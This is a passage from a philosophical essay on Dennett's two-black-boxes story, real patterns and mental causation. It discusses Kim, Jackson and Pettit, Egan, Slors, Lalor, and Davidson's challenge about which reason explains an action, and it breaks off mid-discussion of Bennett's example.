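Al and Bo say that the red strings are true English sentences. Other characters object that some truths are too long to fit into 10,000 bits, and that scientists have since disproved some of the "facts" in the databases. They suggest that a red string is a fairly short English expression of something that box B "believes". Some philosophers in the story also object to this description, and Al and Bo reply that nobody has a better one.

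The objectors are right, and the test for causes explains why. A database compiled in 1990 would have listed Pluto as a planet. Astronomers reclassified Pluto in 2006, but box B would still flash red for "Pluto is a planet" until someone updated its database. Changing the facts affects the light only if the database changes too, whereas changing the database can affect the light on its own. The meanings of English words make no difference either. If English speakers started using "fly" to mean swim, "Whales don't fly" would be false, but box B would still flash red.

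Dennett can replace truth with what box B counts as true without weakening his argument, because the argument was always meant to be about beliefs, which can be false. The woman takes her umbrella because she believes it is raining, and she would take it even if the noise on the window were a neighbour's garden hose.

"What box B counts as true" means more than "what makes box B flash red", so the explanation is not empty. A person who knows what kind of thing is in the database can predict, without having tried it, that "Houses are bigger than peanuts" will turn on the red light. An engineer could also disconnect the lights and still find out what the database contains.

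Truth does help to explain why the two boxes agree. Al and Bo worked separately, in different languages, but they live in the same world and both set out to record facts that people would find useful. Both databases record that whales don't fly partly because whales don't fly. The facts are a common cause of what is in the two databases, just as air pressure affects both the barometer and the weather. Once the databases exist, the facts no longer affect any particular flash, but they explain why nearly everything that counts as true in box A also counts as true in box B. The computer designer Danny Hillis told Dennett that Al and Bo were using the world as a "one-time pad", a secret key shared by the sender and receiver of a coded message.

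Dennett illustrates this with two captives who send each other Morse code by saying true sentences for dashes and false ones for dots. To send the letters N and O, for "no", one of them says that birds lay eggs, then that toads fly, and then says three more true sentences. Guards who know English and Morse code will still miss the message unless they also know which sentences are true.

### Where the boxes get their meaning

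Another objection is that the databases mean something only because Al and Bo gave them a meaning, as people do with a calculator's numerals. Some of the story's philosophers therefore call the content of the boxes a mere imitation. Al and Bo ask whether these critics would change their minds if they had found the two of them inside the boxes, following the same scheme by hand. Dennett adds in the postscript that their presence wouldn't matter, because Bo's brain is a syntactic engine too. The argument that content has no causal role in the computer because the bits account for its behavior would therefore apply equally to Bo and his nerve cells.

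This is a good reply to anyone who thinks content has a causal role in people but not in the boxes. It doesn't refute those who think content has no causal role in either. In the story, some philosophers conclude there is no content anywhere.

In *Darwin's Dangerous Idea*, Dennett also questions whether borrowed meaning is inferior. He imagines someone who wants to be alive in 2401 and so sleeps in a refrigerated capsule inside a giant robot, which must find energy, avoid danger and deal with rival robots for four centuries. The owner can't foresee what will happen, so the robot has to work out its own goals. These may eventually conflict with the owner's interests, for example if another robot talks this one into a different mission.

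Dennett argues that anyone who still insists that all the robot's meanings belong to its owner should also say that human meanings are borrowed, because natural selection built human beings to preserve their genes. The alternative is to accept that a sufficiently complicated artefact can have meanings of its own.

John Searle would reject that choice. He holds that hearts and wings have functions only from the point of view of human beings who care about what they do. On that view, genes have no purposes that anyone could inherit, so people can't have borrowed their meanings from genes. Dennett finds this hard to believe, since it implies that a biologist who says eagles' wings are for flying is no closer to the truth than one who says they are for displaying feathers.

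The causal argument doesn't depend on how this dispute is resolved. Even if Al had copied all his facts from an encyclopedia, so that the content of his database was borrowed twice over, changing an entry could still change which light came on. The objection does affect how far the story supports a claim about minds. Dennett himself says that the boxes are not conscious and are agents only in the minimal sense that a thermostat is.

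### What the red strings have in common

The hardest premise to defend is that no description of form alone would be enough. Some of the story's philosophers say that being red is really a very complicated syntactic property, though they can't say which one. Dennett grants in the postscript that there must be such a property, which he calls "godforsaken and utterly inscrutable". But he claims it can't replace the semantic description, which is compact, explains the regularity, and allows even a child to produce new examples.

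The property can't depend on the string's shape alone. One philosopher in the story sends box B a sentence saying that the box has received that very sentence fewer than 101 times. The light is red the first hundred times and green after that, though the bits are the same each time. A defender of syntax would have to include the state of box B's memory in the description.

But Dennett makes the syntactic description sound more hopeless than it is, because box B's program and database together are one. They determine which light each string will turn on, and they are enormously shorter than a list of the red strings. In the 1995 version, box A adds random bits after the full stop to bring each message up to 10,000. "Houses are bigger than peanuts." takes 248 bits at eight bits per character, which leaves 9,752 to fill, so about 10^2935 different strings all say that houses are bigger than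 peanuts. (Box B has to ignore the filler, so a random change to one bit of such a string would leave the light red about 97% of the time. Dennett overlooked this when he kept the claim that tampering nearly always turns on the amber light. From such changes the scientists could have worked out where each sentence ends, but not which sentences were true.)

The semantic description is also short partly because its human users already know so much. A child can make red strings because the child knows English and a fair amount about houses and peanuts. The description would be far longer if it included this knowledge, as Millhouse's test includes the work that goes into an interpretation. Dennett imagines sending the boxes to Mars, where scientists would notice the regularity but know nothing about ASCII or whales. Being told that the red strings were true sentences of English therefore wouldn't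 help them to make any.

That criticism has force against a description of the red strings in box B, but much less against an explanation of why the boxes agree. Someone with a complete copy of both programs could work out, one string at a time, that each string from button *a* turns on the red light. The programs have no code in common, and Dennett gave Bo a different language so that nobody could explain the agreement by matching up their symbols. The boxes agree because both databases describe the same world. Martians could discover this without knowing much about that world, and they would then understand why two such different machines work together.

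Dennett compares the red strings to sounds that people hear as an English "r" and to things that look red. Neither the sounds nor the red-looking things all share a simple physical feature. A red traffic light stops cars even if red things belong together only because human eyes group them that way, since drivers have such eyes. Box B likewise sorts strings into three groups whether or not anyone is watching, so the groups aren't just a convenience for the people who describe the box.

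A critic can accept all this and still deny that content explains it. In *Author's Reply to Oron Shagrir*, on The Brains Blog, Frances Egan discusses a device whose behaviour depends partly on its surroundings. She argues that the outside facts that matter are ordinary causal facts about how voltages affect the device, and that what its states represent is only a "gloss" on these facts. Someone applying her argument to the boxes would say that whales, books and people typing caused certain patterns in the two databases, and that this history explains why the boxes agree.

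*Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience* (2025) describes Egan's wider view as follows: the mathematical function a structure computes is enough to explain a cognitive ability, and talk of content helps readers see how the theory bears on what interests them. The article disagrees, arguing that some parts of neuroscience need content to explain things. Egan's view works well for the calculator, since "it computes addition" is a short and complete answer, but less well for box B, because mathematics has no name for the function that takes "Whales don't fly" to red and "New York is the capital of Spain" to green. Appealing to the history of the databases has a similar drawback, because identifying which of the countless causal chains matter would mean picking out those that led each database to describe things as they are, and that brings content back in.

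Harbecke and Shagrir, in *From Computational Indeterminacy to the Causal Relevance of Mental Content*, accept that computation doesn't respond to content but deny that this makes content causally idle, because one physical state can carry out several computations at once. For example, a circuit whose output is high only when both inputs are high computes "and" if high voltage stands for true, and "or" if low voltage does. Content could help to settle which of these computations explains what a system does. They leave open how causes at this level are related to physical ones. But changing what high voltage stands for doesn't change any voltage in the circuit, so helping to pick the right description doesn't yet give content a role in producing the output.

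Manipulation can't settle the dispute between Dennett and his critics. If the complicated syntactic property belongs to exactly the strings that box B counts as true, then any experiment that changes whether a string has the property also changes whether box B counts it as true, and the light changes with both. The case for content therefore rests on its being the better explanation, which is all that the postscript to *Two Black Boxes* claims, whereas the earlier footnote in *Real Patterns* claimed a causal power.

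## What the pattern adds to a complete physical account

One objection to calling content part of the better explanation is that an account of every physical step leaves nothing to explain. Nobody has such an account of a brain, but anyone can give one for the Game of Life, so the game is a good place to test the objection.

### A glider destroys a block

A block is a square of four cells that stays the same for ever if nothing comes near it. Here a glider reaches one from the upper left:

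```
tick 0        tick 1        tick 2        tick 3        tick 4
. # . . . .   . . . . . .   . . . . . .   . . . . . .   . . . . . .
. . # . . .   # . # . . .   . . # # . .   . . . . . .   . . . . . .
# # # . . .   . # # # . .   # . . . . .   . # # . . .   . . . . . .
. . . . # #   . # . # # #   . # . . . #   . . . . # .   . . . # . .
. . . . # #   . . . . # #   . . . # . #   . . . . # .   . . . . . .
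```

At tick 5 every cell is off. The cell rule accounts for all of this. The block's top-left cell, for instance, goes off at tick 2 because five of its neighbours were on, comes back on at tick 3 because three were, and goes off for good at tick 4 because only one was. You can work this out without the word "glider", and the glider exerts no further force on the cells.

Most people watching would still say that the glider destroyed the block, and they would know things that are hard to see in a list of cells. If the glider had started 100 squares further back on the same diagonal, the block would have gone in exactly the same way 400 ticks later. Checking this cell by cell, in a rectangle just big enough to hold both objects, would mean applying the rule about four and a half million times. If the glider had passed well to one side, or run into an eater on the way, the block would have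 survived.

These facts also all follow from the cell rule. An observer who mentions the glider separates the possible starting positions that would have destroyed the block from those that wouldn't. That distinction is real by Dennett's test, but a critic can accept this and still think that only the cells cause anything.

### Kim's argument and the powers of tables

Jaegwon Kim applies the same reasoning to minds in his exclusion argument. Suppose an event in the woman's brain is enough to make her arm reach for the umbrella. If her belief also causes the movement, then either the belief is that brain event or the movement has two sufficient causes, like the death of a man hit by two fatal bullets at once. Kim found it incredible that every action would have two sufficient causes, and concluded that mental properties have no effects unless they are physical properties.

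Dennett can't say that the belief is the brain event, because he denies that beliefs are items in the head. But two bullets striking the same victim are a poor model for a pattern and its parts. Either bullet could have missed while the other struck, whereas a glider in the Game of Life can't be removed without changing its cells. The glider and its cells therefore aren't independent causes, as the bullets are. Kim could answer that this only makes the glider redundant.

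Don Ross and David Spurrett replied to Kim and defended Dennett's view of patterns in *What to Say to a Skeptical Metaphysician* (2004). They accuse Kim of confusing the metaphysical notion of cause, on which causes produce their effects at the bottom level of the world, with the notion scientists use. An epidemiologist who says that smoking causes lung cancer doesn't mean that smoking does something in the lungs beyond the chemistry. Kim's argument excludes beliefs as causes in the metaphysical sense, but Ross and Spurrett deny that anything follows about the scientific sense, which is the one that matters to psychology.

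Wallace supported them in *Protecting cognitive scientists from quantum theory*, a commentary on their paper. He argues that if mental states are real in the way that tables are, their causal power "stands and falls with the causal power of almost everything". People are more certain that tables and other large objects affect one another than of any theory of causation, so Wallace calls this result close to a reductio of Kim's argument.

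Kim thought that a table's mass is a property of the whole table but consists in its parts having certain properties and standing in certain relations, so it doesn't compete with those properties and relations. Wallace replies that physics doesn't support this picture of wholes and parts. A helium nucleus weighs about 1% less than its constituents would separately, and a neutron star about 10% less. Physicists define an object's mass by what the object does, for example on a pair of scales, and the law that masses add up is only approximate. Kim could perhaps account for the missing mass by counting the forces that bind the parts together as some of their relations. He would find it harder to answer Wallace's other point, that a solid object is a cloud of vastly many overlapping wavefunctions. It isn't clear what it would mean to say which electron is in which part of a table, so there may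 be no separate small parts for the table's properties to consist in.

Wallace's argument is good evidence that one of Kim's premises is false, but it doesn't establish which one or show that beliefs are causes. A falling barometer is as real as a table, but it doesn't cause storms. The philosopher Barbara Montero objects more generally that explanatory success doesn't show that a property is causal. For example, a caretaker can't set out 23 chairs in several equal rows of more than one chair because 23 is a prime number. That is an excellent explanation, but it would be odd to say that being prime had acted on the chairs.

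An experimenter can move a glider and see whether the block survives, but can't make the prime number 23 divisible by four. Beliefs are like the glider in this respect, since people change one another's beliefs all the time and watch what happens. So Montero's objection blocks the inference from "explains well" to "causes", but experiments could still support a causal claim. That claim seems to be weaker than the word "cause" suggests.

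### Boiling water in a flask

Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit worked out that weaker conclusion in their 1990 essay *Program Explanation*. Someone heats water in a closed glass flask until it boils, and the flask cracks. One explanation is that the water was boiling. Another is that a particular group of fast molecules struck a particular bond in the glass and broke it.

A property is causally efficacious if its presence itself produces the effect. Jackson and Pettit deny that the temperature of the water is efficacious, for these reasons:

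- It helps to crack the flask only if something else does, namely the momentum of certain molecules.
- It doesn't first produce that momentum, which then cracks the flask, in the way that a burning fuse sets off a charge that breaks a window.
- It doesn't join forces with the momentum either, as two people do when they push a car.

Yet the temperature is obviously relevant. At boiling point there are so many fast molecules that some group is almost certain to break a bond, and if the group that actually did so had been elsewhere, another would have done the same. A property is causally relevant, in this sense, if its presence ensures that some efficacious property or other is present. Jackson and Pettit allow that making this very likely is enough. They compare such a property to a computer program, which ensures that certain things will happen although the electronics alone makes them happen.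 A program explanation cites a property of this kind.

A program explanation can contain information that the full physical story of one event lacks. Someone who knows only which molecules hit which bond doesn't know that the flask would have cracked anyway. Likewise, a glider on the right diagonal ensures that the right cells will come on beside the block. Given what else the woman believes and wants, her belief that it is raining ensures that some state of her brain will send her hand to the umbrella stand.

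The definition needs tightening, because water that is boiling on a Tuesday also ensures that there are enough fast molecules, but the day has nothing to do with the crack. An explanation should therefore leave out anything that could be dropped without loss. Kim's more basic complaint was that such properties give information about causes without being causes themselves. Jackson and Pettit more or less agree, since they grant that the temperature produces nothing. They deny only that a property has to be efficacious to be causally relevant.

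### Slors on what Dennett can have

In *Intentional Systems Theory, Mental Causation and Empathic Resonance*, Slors (2007) considers whether relevance is enough for beliefs. He likes Dennett's refusal to treat beliefs as things in the head, and says that "a belief" is no more a thing than "a fatigue" is. But he thinks most philosophers find the theory unconvincing because Dennett never addresses mental causation directly. Fodor's definition of realism about beliefs requires that they cause behaviour. In Slors's view, Dennett doesn't meet this requirement by showing that beliefs are real patterns or by comparing them to centres of gravity, which many philosophers refuse to call real because they don't do anything.

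Slors's remedy is to add urges to the account. People who see somebody scowl tend to scowl very slightly themselves, usually without noticing, and so feel a little of the other person's anger. Slors calls this empathic resonance and thinks it usually comes before the intentional stance. An observer first picks up an urge behind someone's gesture and then interprets it in terms of beliefs and desires. The urges are real internal states that the agent feels, so they could cause behaviour. Beliefs and desires are only interpretations of these urges, and Slors says interpretations can't cause anything.

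He then gives beliefs and desires causal relevance. If an eraser is correctly described as elastic, it has some molecular structure that will let it bend, even though the description doesn't say what bends it. Similarly, when a belief and a desire are the best interpretation of someone, the person must be in some internal state that will produce roughly the actions they predict. Slors writes of approximation because he doesn't think a strict law connects the two. He regards this as more realistic than a perfect match, because everyday talk of beliefs and desires is very successful at predicting people but not infallible.

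On this account, practical reasoning still affects what people do. Weighing reasons means interpreting one's own urges, attending to some and disregarding others, and this changes which urges lead to action. The felt urges also explain the sense of actually doing something, which the psychologist Daniel Wegner called an internal "oomph". Pairing beliefs with actions doesn't explain that sense.

Adding urges doesn't solve the original problem. Slors admits that the feeling may be a by-product of the brain state that actually causes the behavior, and Kim's argument applies to a felt urge as directly as to a belief. The proposal also depends on a view of conscious feeling that Dennett rejects. And the fact that attributing beliefs is a kind of interpretation doesn't show that beliefs can't cause anything. Rain can make people wet even though a map of it can't. On Dennett's view, an observer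 attributes a pattern that would be there even if no one attributed it, and Slors agrees that being interpretable in this way is an objective property.

Slors also overlooks the footnote to *Real Patterns* and the story of the two black boxes, both of which are about causation. But his objection still holds if it is put differently. In both places Dennett describes how an outcome would change if something else changed, and the boiling water passes that test too. A string whose content box B counts as true ensures that the processor will receive one of the countless sequences of bits that it turns into a 1, but the processor responds to the bits. So Dennett has shown at most that content is causally relevant, while he claims a causal power in the footnote.

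Dennett could reply that efficacy matters little. If beliefs lack it for the same reason as the temperature of boiling water, the problem is not specific to beliefs. Even the momentum of the water molecules may lack it. Wallace takes particles to be patterns in quantum fields, and suggests that the fields may turn out to be patterns in something deeper. If the effects of every pattern are really due to whatever it is a pattern in, and there is no lowest level, then nothing is efficacious.

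That seems a good reply about beliefs, but it doesn't settle whether their content is relevant, because a belief could be relevant to an action for some reason other than what it is about.

### Changing what a thought is about

As with the strings sent to box B, nobody can change the content of a thought without changing something physical. If Putnam and Burge are right, though, that physical change can be in the head or in its surroundings, and neither kind of change isolates the effect of content.

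An experimenter could change what is in the head, for instance by telling the woman that the rain has stopped. She leaves her umbrella behind, but her brain has changed as well as her belief, and a critic will attribute her behavior to the change in her brain. Or the experimenter could change only the surroundings, as in the move from Earth to the planet with XYZ. This changes the content but not the behavior, since Oscar and his duplicate both fill a glass at the tap. So the fact that a thirsty person's thoughts are about H2O can't be what ensures that the person's brain will send a hand to the tap.

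Dennett can fall back on a content that the two men share, such as that the stuff in the tap is good to drink. That is enough to predict what both will do, and most explanations of filling a glass need nothing more. But an observer can then choose a narrower or broader content depending on how many cases the explanation has to cover, so a critic may suspect that contents are a matter of convenience.

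### Edges, shadows and a textbook that didn't sell

In *How to Think about Mental Content*, Egan defends a version of that suspicion for cognitive science. She holds that content is only a gloss on a theory's mathematics.

Reaching for a cup is one of her examples. To plan the movement, the brain has to subtract the position of the hand from the position of the cup. If the cup is 30 centimetres ahead and 10 to the right, and the hand is 12 ahead and 4 to the left, the hand has to travel 18 centimetres forward and 14 to the right:

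(30, 10) − (12, −4) = (18, 14)

A sailor who knows the positions of a ship and a buried treasure relative to the home port can do the same subtraction to set a course. The mathematics is part of the theory in both cases, but whether the numbers stand for hands and cups or for ships and treasure depends on what the mechanism is used for.

Egan uses a story much like Oscar's to argue that this second kind of content is a gloss. A visual mechanism called Visua responds to the edges of objects. On another planet, where light behaves differently, an identical mechanism computes the same function but responds to shadows, which helps creatures there see what is around them. A publisher who wants to sell one textbook on both planets has the author say that the mechanism represents "edgedows", a category that covers edges and shadows. The book sells badly because readers on each planet need an appendix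 explaining how edgedows help anyone see. Nothing about the mechanism makes "edge" more accurate than "edgedow", but "edge" is more helpful to readers who want to know how people on Earth see.

Dennett would agree with much of Egan's view. Both think it is pointless to look for the one correct content of a frog's brain state that might be about flies, food or small dark moving things. But Egan holds that the mathematics and some general facts about the surroundings are, strictly speaking, enough to explain how a mechanism helps a creature succeed. Dennett thinks that someone who leaves out content misses something real.

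Errors show most clearly what the gloss adds. In dim light, Visua may respond to a shadow as it would to an edge. It still computes the same function as always and makes no mathematical error, so its response is a mistake only because the creature is trying to see what is there. Egan accepts that theorists start from such facts, since they want to know how people manage to see or to grasp a cup. So even if content plays no part in the mechanism, it is part of the description of what the mechanism is supposed to explain.

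Her argument also does not extend to beliefs. It concerns sciences that try to explain how minds represent things at all, and she sets aside those that take this ability for granted, as everyday explanations of action do. The readers of her textbook could do without the word "edge", but it is much less clear that anyone could explain, without mentioning rain, why the woman went back for her umbrella.

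### Driving to the Pacific

Lalor thinks philosophers, including Dennett, reach conclusions like these because they locate causal powers inside the head. Dennett conceded that meanings can't directly cause anything and looked only for a reliable match between meanings and the brain states that can. Lalor thinks this concession was unnecessary, because what a person's intention can bring about depends on maps, roads and other people as well as on nerve cells.

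Lalor's example is a man named Theo, who leaves his home in Missouri to see the Pacific. On a distant planet, a duplicate of Theo sets out to see what people there call the Pacific. Their brains and lives have been exactly alike until they leave, but the roads on the two planets are laid out differently. Theo follows Route 66 through Oklahoma and New Mexico to southern California, while the duplicate's Route 66 bends north into a place called Colorado. The same brain states have led to different journeys, and Lalor concludes that only the men's intentions predict where each will go.

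The example doesn't isolate the intentions, because the roads differ too. Suppose someone moved Theo to his duplicate's driveway overnight without his noticing. He would follow the duplicate's road signs to the duplicate's ocean, though he still meant to reach the one on Earth. His route depends on his brain and the roads, whichever ocean he has in mind. Lalor could answer that Theo would have failed to do what he set out to do, so he and his duplicate would be doing different things even while making the same movements. That is true, but it gives content a role only in describing Theo's failure, not in causing him to turn the wheel.

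Lalor has a better argument, which doesn't need a second planet. Theo could find his way by a map, a travel agent, a friendly pedestrian or the position of the sun. If he leaves the motorway at the wrong exit, the next sign will send him back. Given that he intends to reach the Pacific and has the skills to get there, the details of what his brain does on the way make little difference to whether he arrives:

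P(arrives | intention, skills, brain details) ≈ P(arrives | intention, skills)

Philosophers say in such a case that the intention "screens off" the details. For a single turn of the wheel, the screening goes the other way. Someone who knew the exact state of Theo's brain and muscles and of the road in front of him could predict the turn, and would gain nothing from being told where he was going:

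P(turns left now | brain, road, intention) = P(turns left now | brain, road)

What the intention adds depends on which effect we want to explain. Dennett's concession is about effects like the turn of the wheel, so he can keep it and still agree with Lalor about the arrival. An engineer who followed every signal from Theo's eyes to his hands could explain each bend in the route and still be surprised to find him on a beach after a closed road and two wrong exits.

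## Which belief explains an action

Suppose Theo also has a sister in Los Angeles and wants to visit her. Either aim would have taken him to California, so his arrival doesn't show which one explains the trip. People often have several reasons for what they do, and anyone who explains an action by a belief has to pick the right one. A separate problem arises if two observers attribute different beliefs to the same person and predict her behaviour equally well.

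### Two reasons to take an umbrella

The woman believes that it is raining. She also believes that she promised to return her colleague's umbrella today. Either belief would make it reasonable to take the umbrella to work. Suppose she takes it because of the rain and doesn't think about the promise. She still believes that she made the promise, and would say so if anyone asked, but that belief isn't why she took the umbrella.

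Donald Davidson pointed out in 1963 that a person can have a reason to do something, and do it, without acting for that reason. He concluded that the reason a person acts on is the one that causes the action. Queloz (2018), in *Davidsonian Causalism and Wittgensteinian Anti-Causalism*, calls this argument Davidson's Challenge and treats it as an inference to the best explanation, since Davidson saw no other good account of the difference between merely having a reason and acting for it. The argument persuaded most philosophers. Kietzmann (2022) describes causalism, the view that explaining an action by a reason means explaining it causally, as still dominant, though it has prominent critics.

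The challenge is awkward for Dennett because the intentional stance predicts what a rational agent would do, and here both beliefs lead to the same prediction. Fritts explains in *Reasons Explanations (of Actions) as Structural Explanations* that a non-causal account must connect a person's reasons to what she actually does, not just to what she ought to do. Davidson anticipated the reply that a belief explains an action by placing the action in a larger pattern. He agreed that it does, but a cause and its effect also form a pattern, so the reply doesn't show that the explanation is non-causal.

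### Looking at the wider pattern

Curry thinks Gilbert Ryle's account of belief could already meet the challenge. His example is Patrick, a student who fetches a bottle of Soylent, a meal-replacement drink, from the fridge. Patrick believes that Soylent is filling and that it is delicious, but this time he fetches it because he is hungry. Curry argues that the case is puzzling only because the description of the action leaves too much out. Patrick walks to the fridge hungrily, not gluttonously, and his belief that Soylent is filling is the one that fits this fuller description.

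Curry accepts that the two walks might look and sound exactly alike. If "hungrily" just means that Patrick went because he was hungry, the description assumes the answer. The reply works better if the word also covers what Patrick would do in other circumstances. If the Soylent had run out, a hungry man would probably have taken a sandwich, while a man who wanted the taste might have gone without.

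Curry also doubts that each action has a single main reason, because different questions about an action have different answers. Patrick's belief that there is a bottle in the fridge explains why he went to the fridge, and his belief that Soylent is nutritious could explain why he chose Soylent. This point doesn't help with the umbrella case, because the rain and the promise are both possible answers to the same question.

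Queloz finds a similar reply in Ludwig Wittgenstein's work. On this view, the reason someone acted on is the one that makes the most sense of her behaviour as a whole, including what she says about it. Wittgenstein imagined walking along a river with a student, James Taylor, who suddenly stretches out his arm and pushes him in. Taylor might have been pointing at something, or he might have subconsciously hated Wittgenstein. Wittgenstein would accept the first explanation if there was a church steeple in view, Taylor had never seemed unfriendly, and people knew Taylor to be truthful.

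In the woman's case too, her behaviour would usually show why she took the umbrella. If she looks at the sky before she picks it up, opens it at the gate and brings it home in the evening, she probably didn't take it because of the promise. What she says about her reasons is also evidence, but she could be wrong. In one of Davidson's examples, someone poisons Charles and wants both to save him pain and to get him out of the way. The poisoner may be mistaken about which motive they acted on.

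Evidence of this kind helps an observer find out which reason she acted on, but Davidson also wanted to know what makes it the reason she acted on. The philosopher William Child, whom Queloz quotes, draws a comparison with birdsong. A birdwatcher can tell a garden warbler's song from a blackcap's by its pitch and by how sustained it is, but the songs also have different causes, since different kinds of bird produce them. The evidence that someone acted on a particular reason could likewise be evidence of a cause. Queloz replies that the example shows only that there could be a causal difference, not that there must be one.

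### What she would have done otherwise

Someone who thinks that beliefs are patterns can also appeal to what a person would have done in other circumstances. Dennett needs to include this anyway. In *Interpretivism*, Byrne discusses a view he finds in both Dennett and Davidson, that a person believes something if and only if an ideal, suitably informed interpreter would attribute that belief. The view also holds that this is true a priori, so it can be known without evidence from experience. Byrne imagines a walker who glimpses a rabbit in the grass, shows no sign of having seen it, and soon forgets about it. An observer who knew only the walker's actual behavior would have no reason to attribute a belief about a rabbit. But if the walker had met a rabbit hunter a moment later, he would have mentioned the rabbit.

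Byrne takes this to refute interpretivism, because real interpreters don't know enough about what people would have done. That is a good objection to the claim that an ideal version of an ordinary observer could discover everything a person believes. It is weaker against the claim that beliefs are patterns, since Dennett says a pattern can exist even if no one can find it.

For the umbrella, the obvious test is to remove one reason at a time:

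| | She acts on the rain, and the promise wouldn't have been enough | She acts on the promise, and the rain wouldn't have been enough | Either reason would have been enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rain, but a promise | leaves it | takes it | takes it |
| Rain, but no promise | takes it | leaves it | takes it |

The first two columns distinguish the reasons without mentioning anything inside her head. The third is the difficult case. Suppose that on a dry day she would have remembered the promise at the door and taken the umbrella anyway. She would then have taken it without either one of the reasons, although she actually took it because of the rain.

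An observer could look for smaller differences. Without the rain, she might have picked up the umbrella ten seconds later, after remembering the promise. But two women could behave the same way in every situation, even when asked for their reasons, although one had thought of the rain and the other of the promise.

Dennett could deny that there is any fact about which reason each woman acted on. This is sometimes the right answer. Wittgenstein thought that two conflicting explanations of an action, such as love and hatred, could both be correct. But Dennett's denial is hard to accept when one of the reasons never crossed the person's mind. The alternative is to admit that something inside her determines which reason she acted on.

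### An inner event without an inner belief

That admission does not require beliefs to be items in the head. Davidson himself denied that beliefs are little entities in the brain. He held that an action is usually caused by an event, such as noticing or remembering something. Hearing the rain is such an event, unlike believing that it is raining.

Child explains how a belief can still belong to a causal explanation. If someone strikes a glass and it breaks, we can say that it broke because it was fragile. Ryle used a similar example to contrast beliefs with causes like the blow. Child still regards the explanation as causal, because it is true only if something, here the blow, caused the glass to break. Similarly, a driver's drunkenness can explain a crash even if nobody knows exactly what went wrong. Child's doctoral thesis, *Causation and Interpretation* (1989), argues that one can hold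 that interpretation is the key to what thoughts are and still accept that explanations of action are causal. Beliefs therefore don't have to be separate objects that act on one another.

This suggests an answer to Davidson. Suppose a glass with a cracked rim and a weak stem breaks when someone knocks it over. If the break started at the crack, the crack explains it, even though the stem might have given way a moment later. In the same way, the woman's belief about the rain explains her action because hearing the rain led her to reach for the umbrella. Her belief about the promise doesn't explain it, because she didn't think about the promise.

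The wider pattern still matters, because a burst of activity in nerve cells counts as noticing the rain only because of what usually causes it and what she then says and does. The pattern links the event to a belief, and the event's effects determine whether that belief explains the action. Dennett can accept this because, although he denies that each belief is a separate item in the head, he doesn't deny that events in the head cause actions. But he would have to give up the idea that a person's actual and possible behaviour settles every question about her reasons.

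An inner cause isn't enough by itself either. Davidson imagined a climber who is holding another man on a rope, wants to be rid of the weight and danger, and knows he could do so by loosening his grip. The thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. His belief and desire caused this, but he didn't do it for that reason, or even on purpose. Davidson gave up hope of spelling out the right way for a reason to cause an action. What the climber would have done next may help distinguish the cases. If the rope had caught on his glove, a man who meant to let go would have shaken it free, while the unnerved man would probably have grabbed it.

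Capraru, in *Why are people often rational?*, thinks that critics of causalism have answered Davidson's challenge, but offers a different argument for causalism. People often do what they have reason to do, and this would be a huge coincidence if their reasons didn't causally explain their actions. Dennett can partly answer this by saying that evolution and learning have shaped brains to produce mostly reasonable behavior. That could explain why people are rational in general, but not why the woman acted on one good reason rather than the other.

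### Ella, Brown and Jones

The woman's beliefs have not been in doubt so far, but in Dennett's example of Ella, there may be no fact about which of two observers is right about her beliefs. He calls the observers Brown and Jones, like the two men who bet on dots. They broadly agree about her beliefs and desires but differ on some details. Brown made fewer mistakes than Jones about the dots, but with Ella neither is more accurate.

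Dennett doesn't give any numbers, but suppose that each man makes 1,000 predictions, with these results:

| | Cases | Brown right | Jones right |
|---|---|---|---|
| They agree and are right | 850 | 850 | 850 |
| They agree and are wrong | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| They disagree and only Brown is right | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| They disagree and only Jones is right | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| They disagree and both are wrong | 20 | 0 | 0 |
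| Total | 1,000 | 900 | 900 |

(They can disagree and both be wrong if, for example, Brown expects Ella to order steak, Jones expects lobster, and she orders soup.)

Brown and Jones each predict correctly 90% of the time. If Brown did better when Ella was at work and Jones did better when she was at home, a third observer could combine their methods and be right as many as 950 times. Dennett says that a person's beliefs are those in the most predictive interpretation, so Ella's beliefs would be those in the combined one. He therefore imagines that there is no pattern in the two men's successes that either could use to improve.

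In one of their disagreements, Brown predicts that Ella will kill herself and Jones predicts that she won't. Dennett argues that even if Brown turns out to be right, his interpretation isn't necessarily better. Jones can treat the failure as noise, just as Brown does when he is wrong about what Ella will order for dinner. Dennett accepts that the evidence would favour Brown in the last moments before she acted, and that a close enough look might have revealed the outcome earlier. But he says that anyone who looked that closely would have left the intentional stance for the design or physical stance.

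A tie is less plausible here than in the dinner example. A person who has been thinking about suicide for weeks often behaves differently in other ways, such as how she talks to friends or whether she makes plans for the summer. If Jones missed these changes, his mistakes in those weeks would form a pattern, and he could learn from them. Dennett's example is more convincing if Ella's decision is sudden.

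The tie in the table could also be luck, because only 100 of the cases favour one man over the other. Even if Brown would win 55% of such cases in the long run, he would have about an 18% chance of winning no more than 50 of the first 100. Dennett claims only that a lasting tie is possible, and he doesn't think that every interpretation is defensible. An interpretation is wrong if someone can save it only by supposing, for example, that Ella mistook bullets for chocolates wrapped in foil.

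### Fahrenheit and Celsius

The philosopher W. V. Quine argued that two manuals for translating a language could fit all the evidence and still conflict, with no fact about which was correct. Dennett and Davidson both accepted this and applied it to beliefs. Davidson argued that it is harmless, using his comparison with temperature scales. An interpreter uses her own sentences to keep track of another person's thoughts, and more than one set of sentences can serve this purpose.

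A simple formula connects the two common temperature scales:

F = 1.8 × C + 32

Some differences between interpreters are like the difference between a forecast of 32 degrees Fahrenheit and one of 0 degrees Celsius. Both forecasters expect the puddles to freeze, and anyone can convert temperatures from one scale to the other without losing information. Similarly, one interpreter might say that the woman thinks it's raining, and another that she thinks rain is falling. If this never leads them to different predictions, they differ only in wording.

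Dennett calls the comparison to Fahrenheit and Celsius flawed because no formula could convert Brown's account of Ella into Jones's. A forecaster who switches temperature scales never has to change a bet, but Brown would have to change 120 of his if he adopted Jones's account.

Two interpretations can differ in substance even if they lead to the same predictions. Dennett describes two people who agree about everything a certain machine will do but think it is carrying out different programs. Both say it occasionally makes errors, but they disagree about which of its actions are errors. Dennett thinks the question of which program it is really carrying out has no answer.

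### A fly or a piece of bark

Dennett described Jonathan Bennett as believing that the content of a thought can always be highly determinate. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, Bennett denied holding this view and called Dennett's case for some indeterminacy "unanswerable". He objected that Dennett made interpretation look like guesswork with few constraints, when behaviour can provide good grounds for preferring one attribution to another.

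Bennett's example is an animal that snaps at small dark things. These are usually flies, but sometimes the wind blows a piece of bark past and the animal eats that. There are several ways to describe what it believes:

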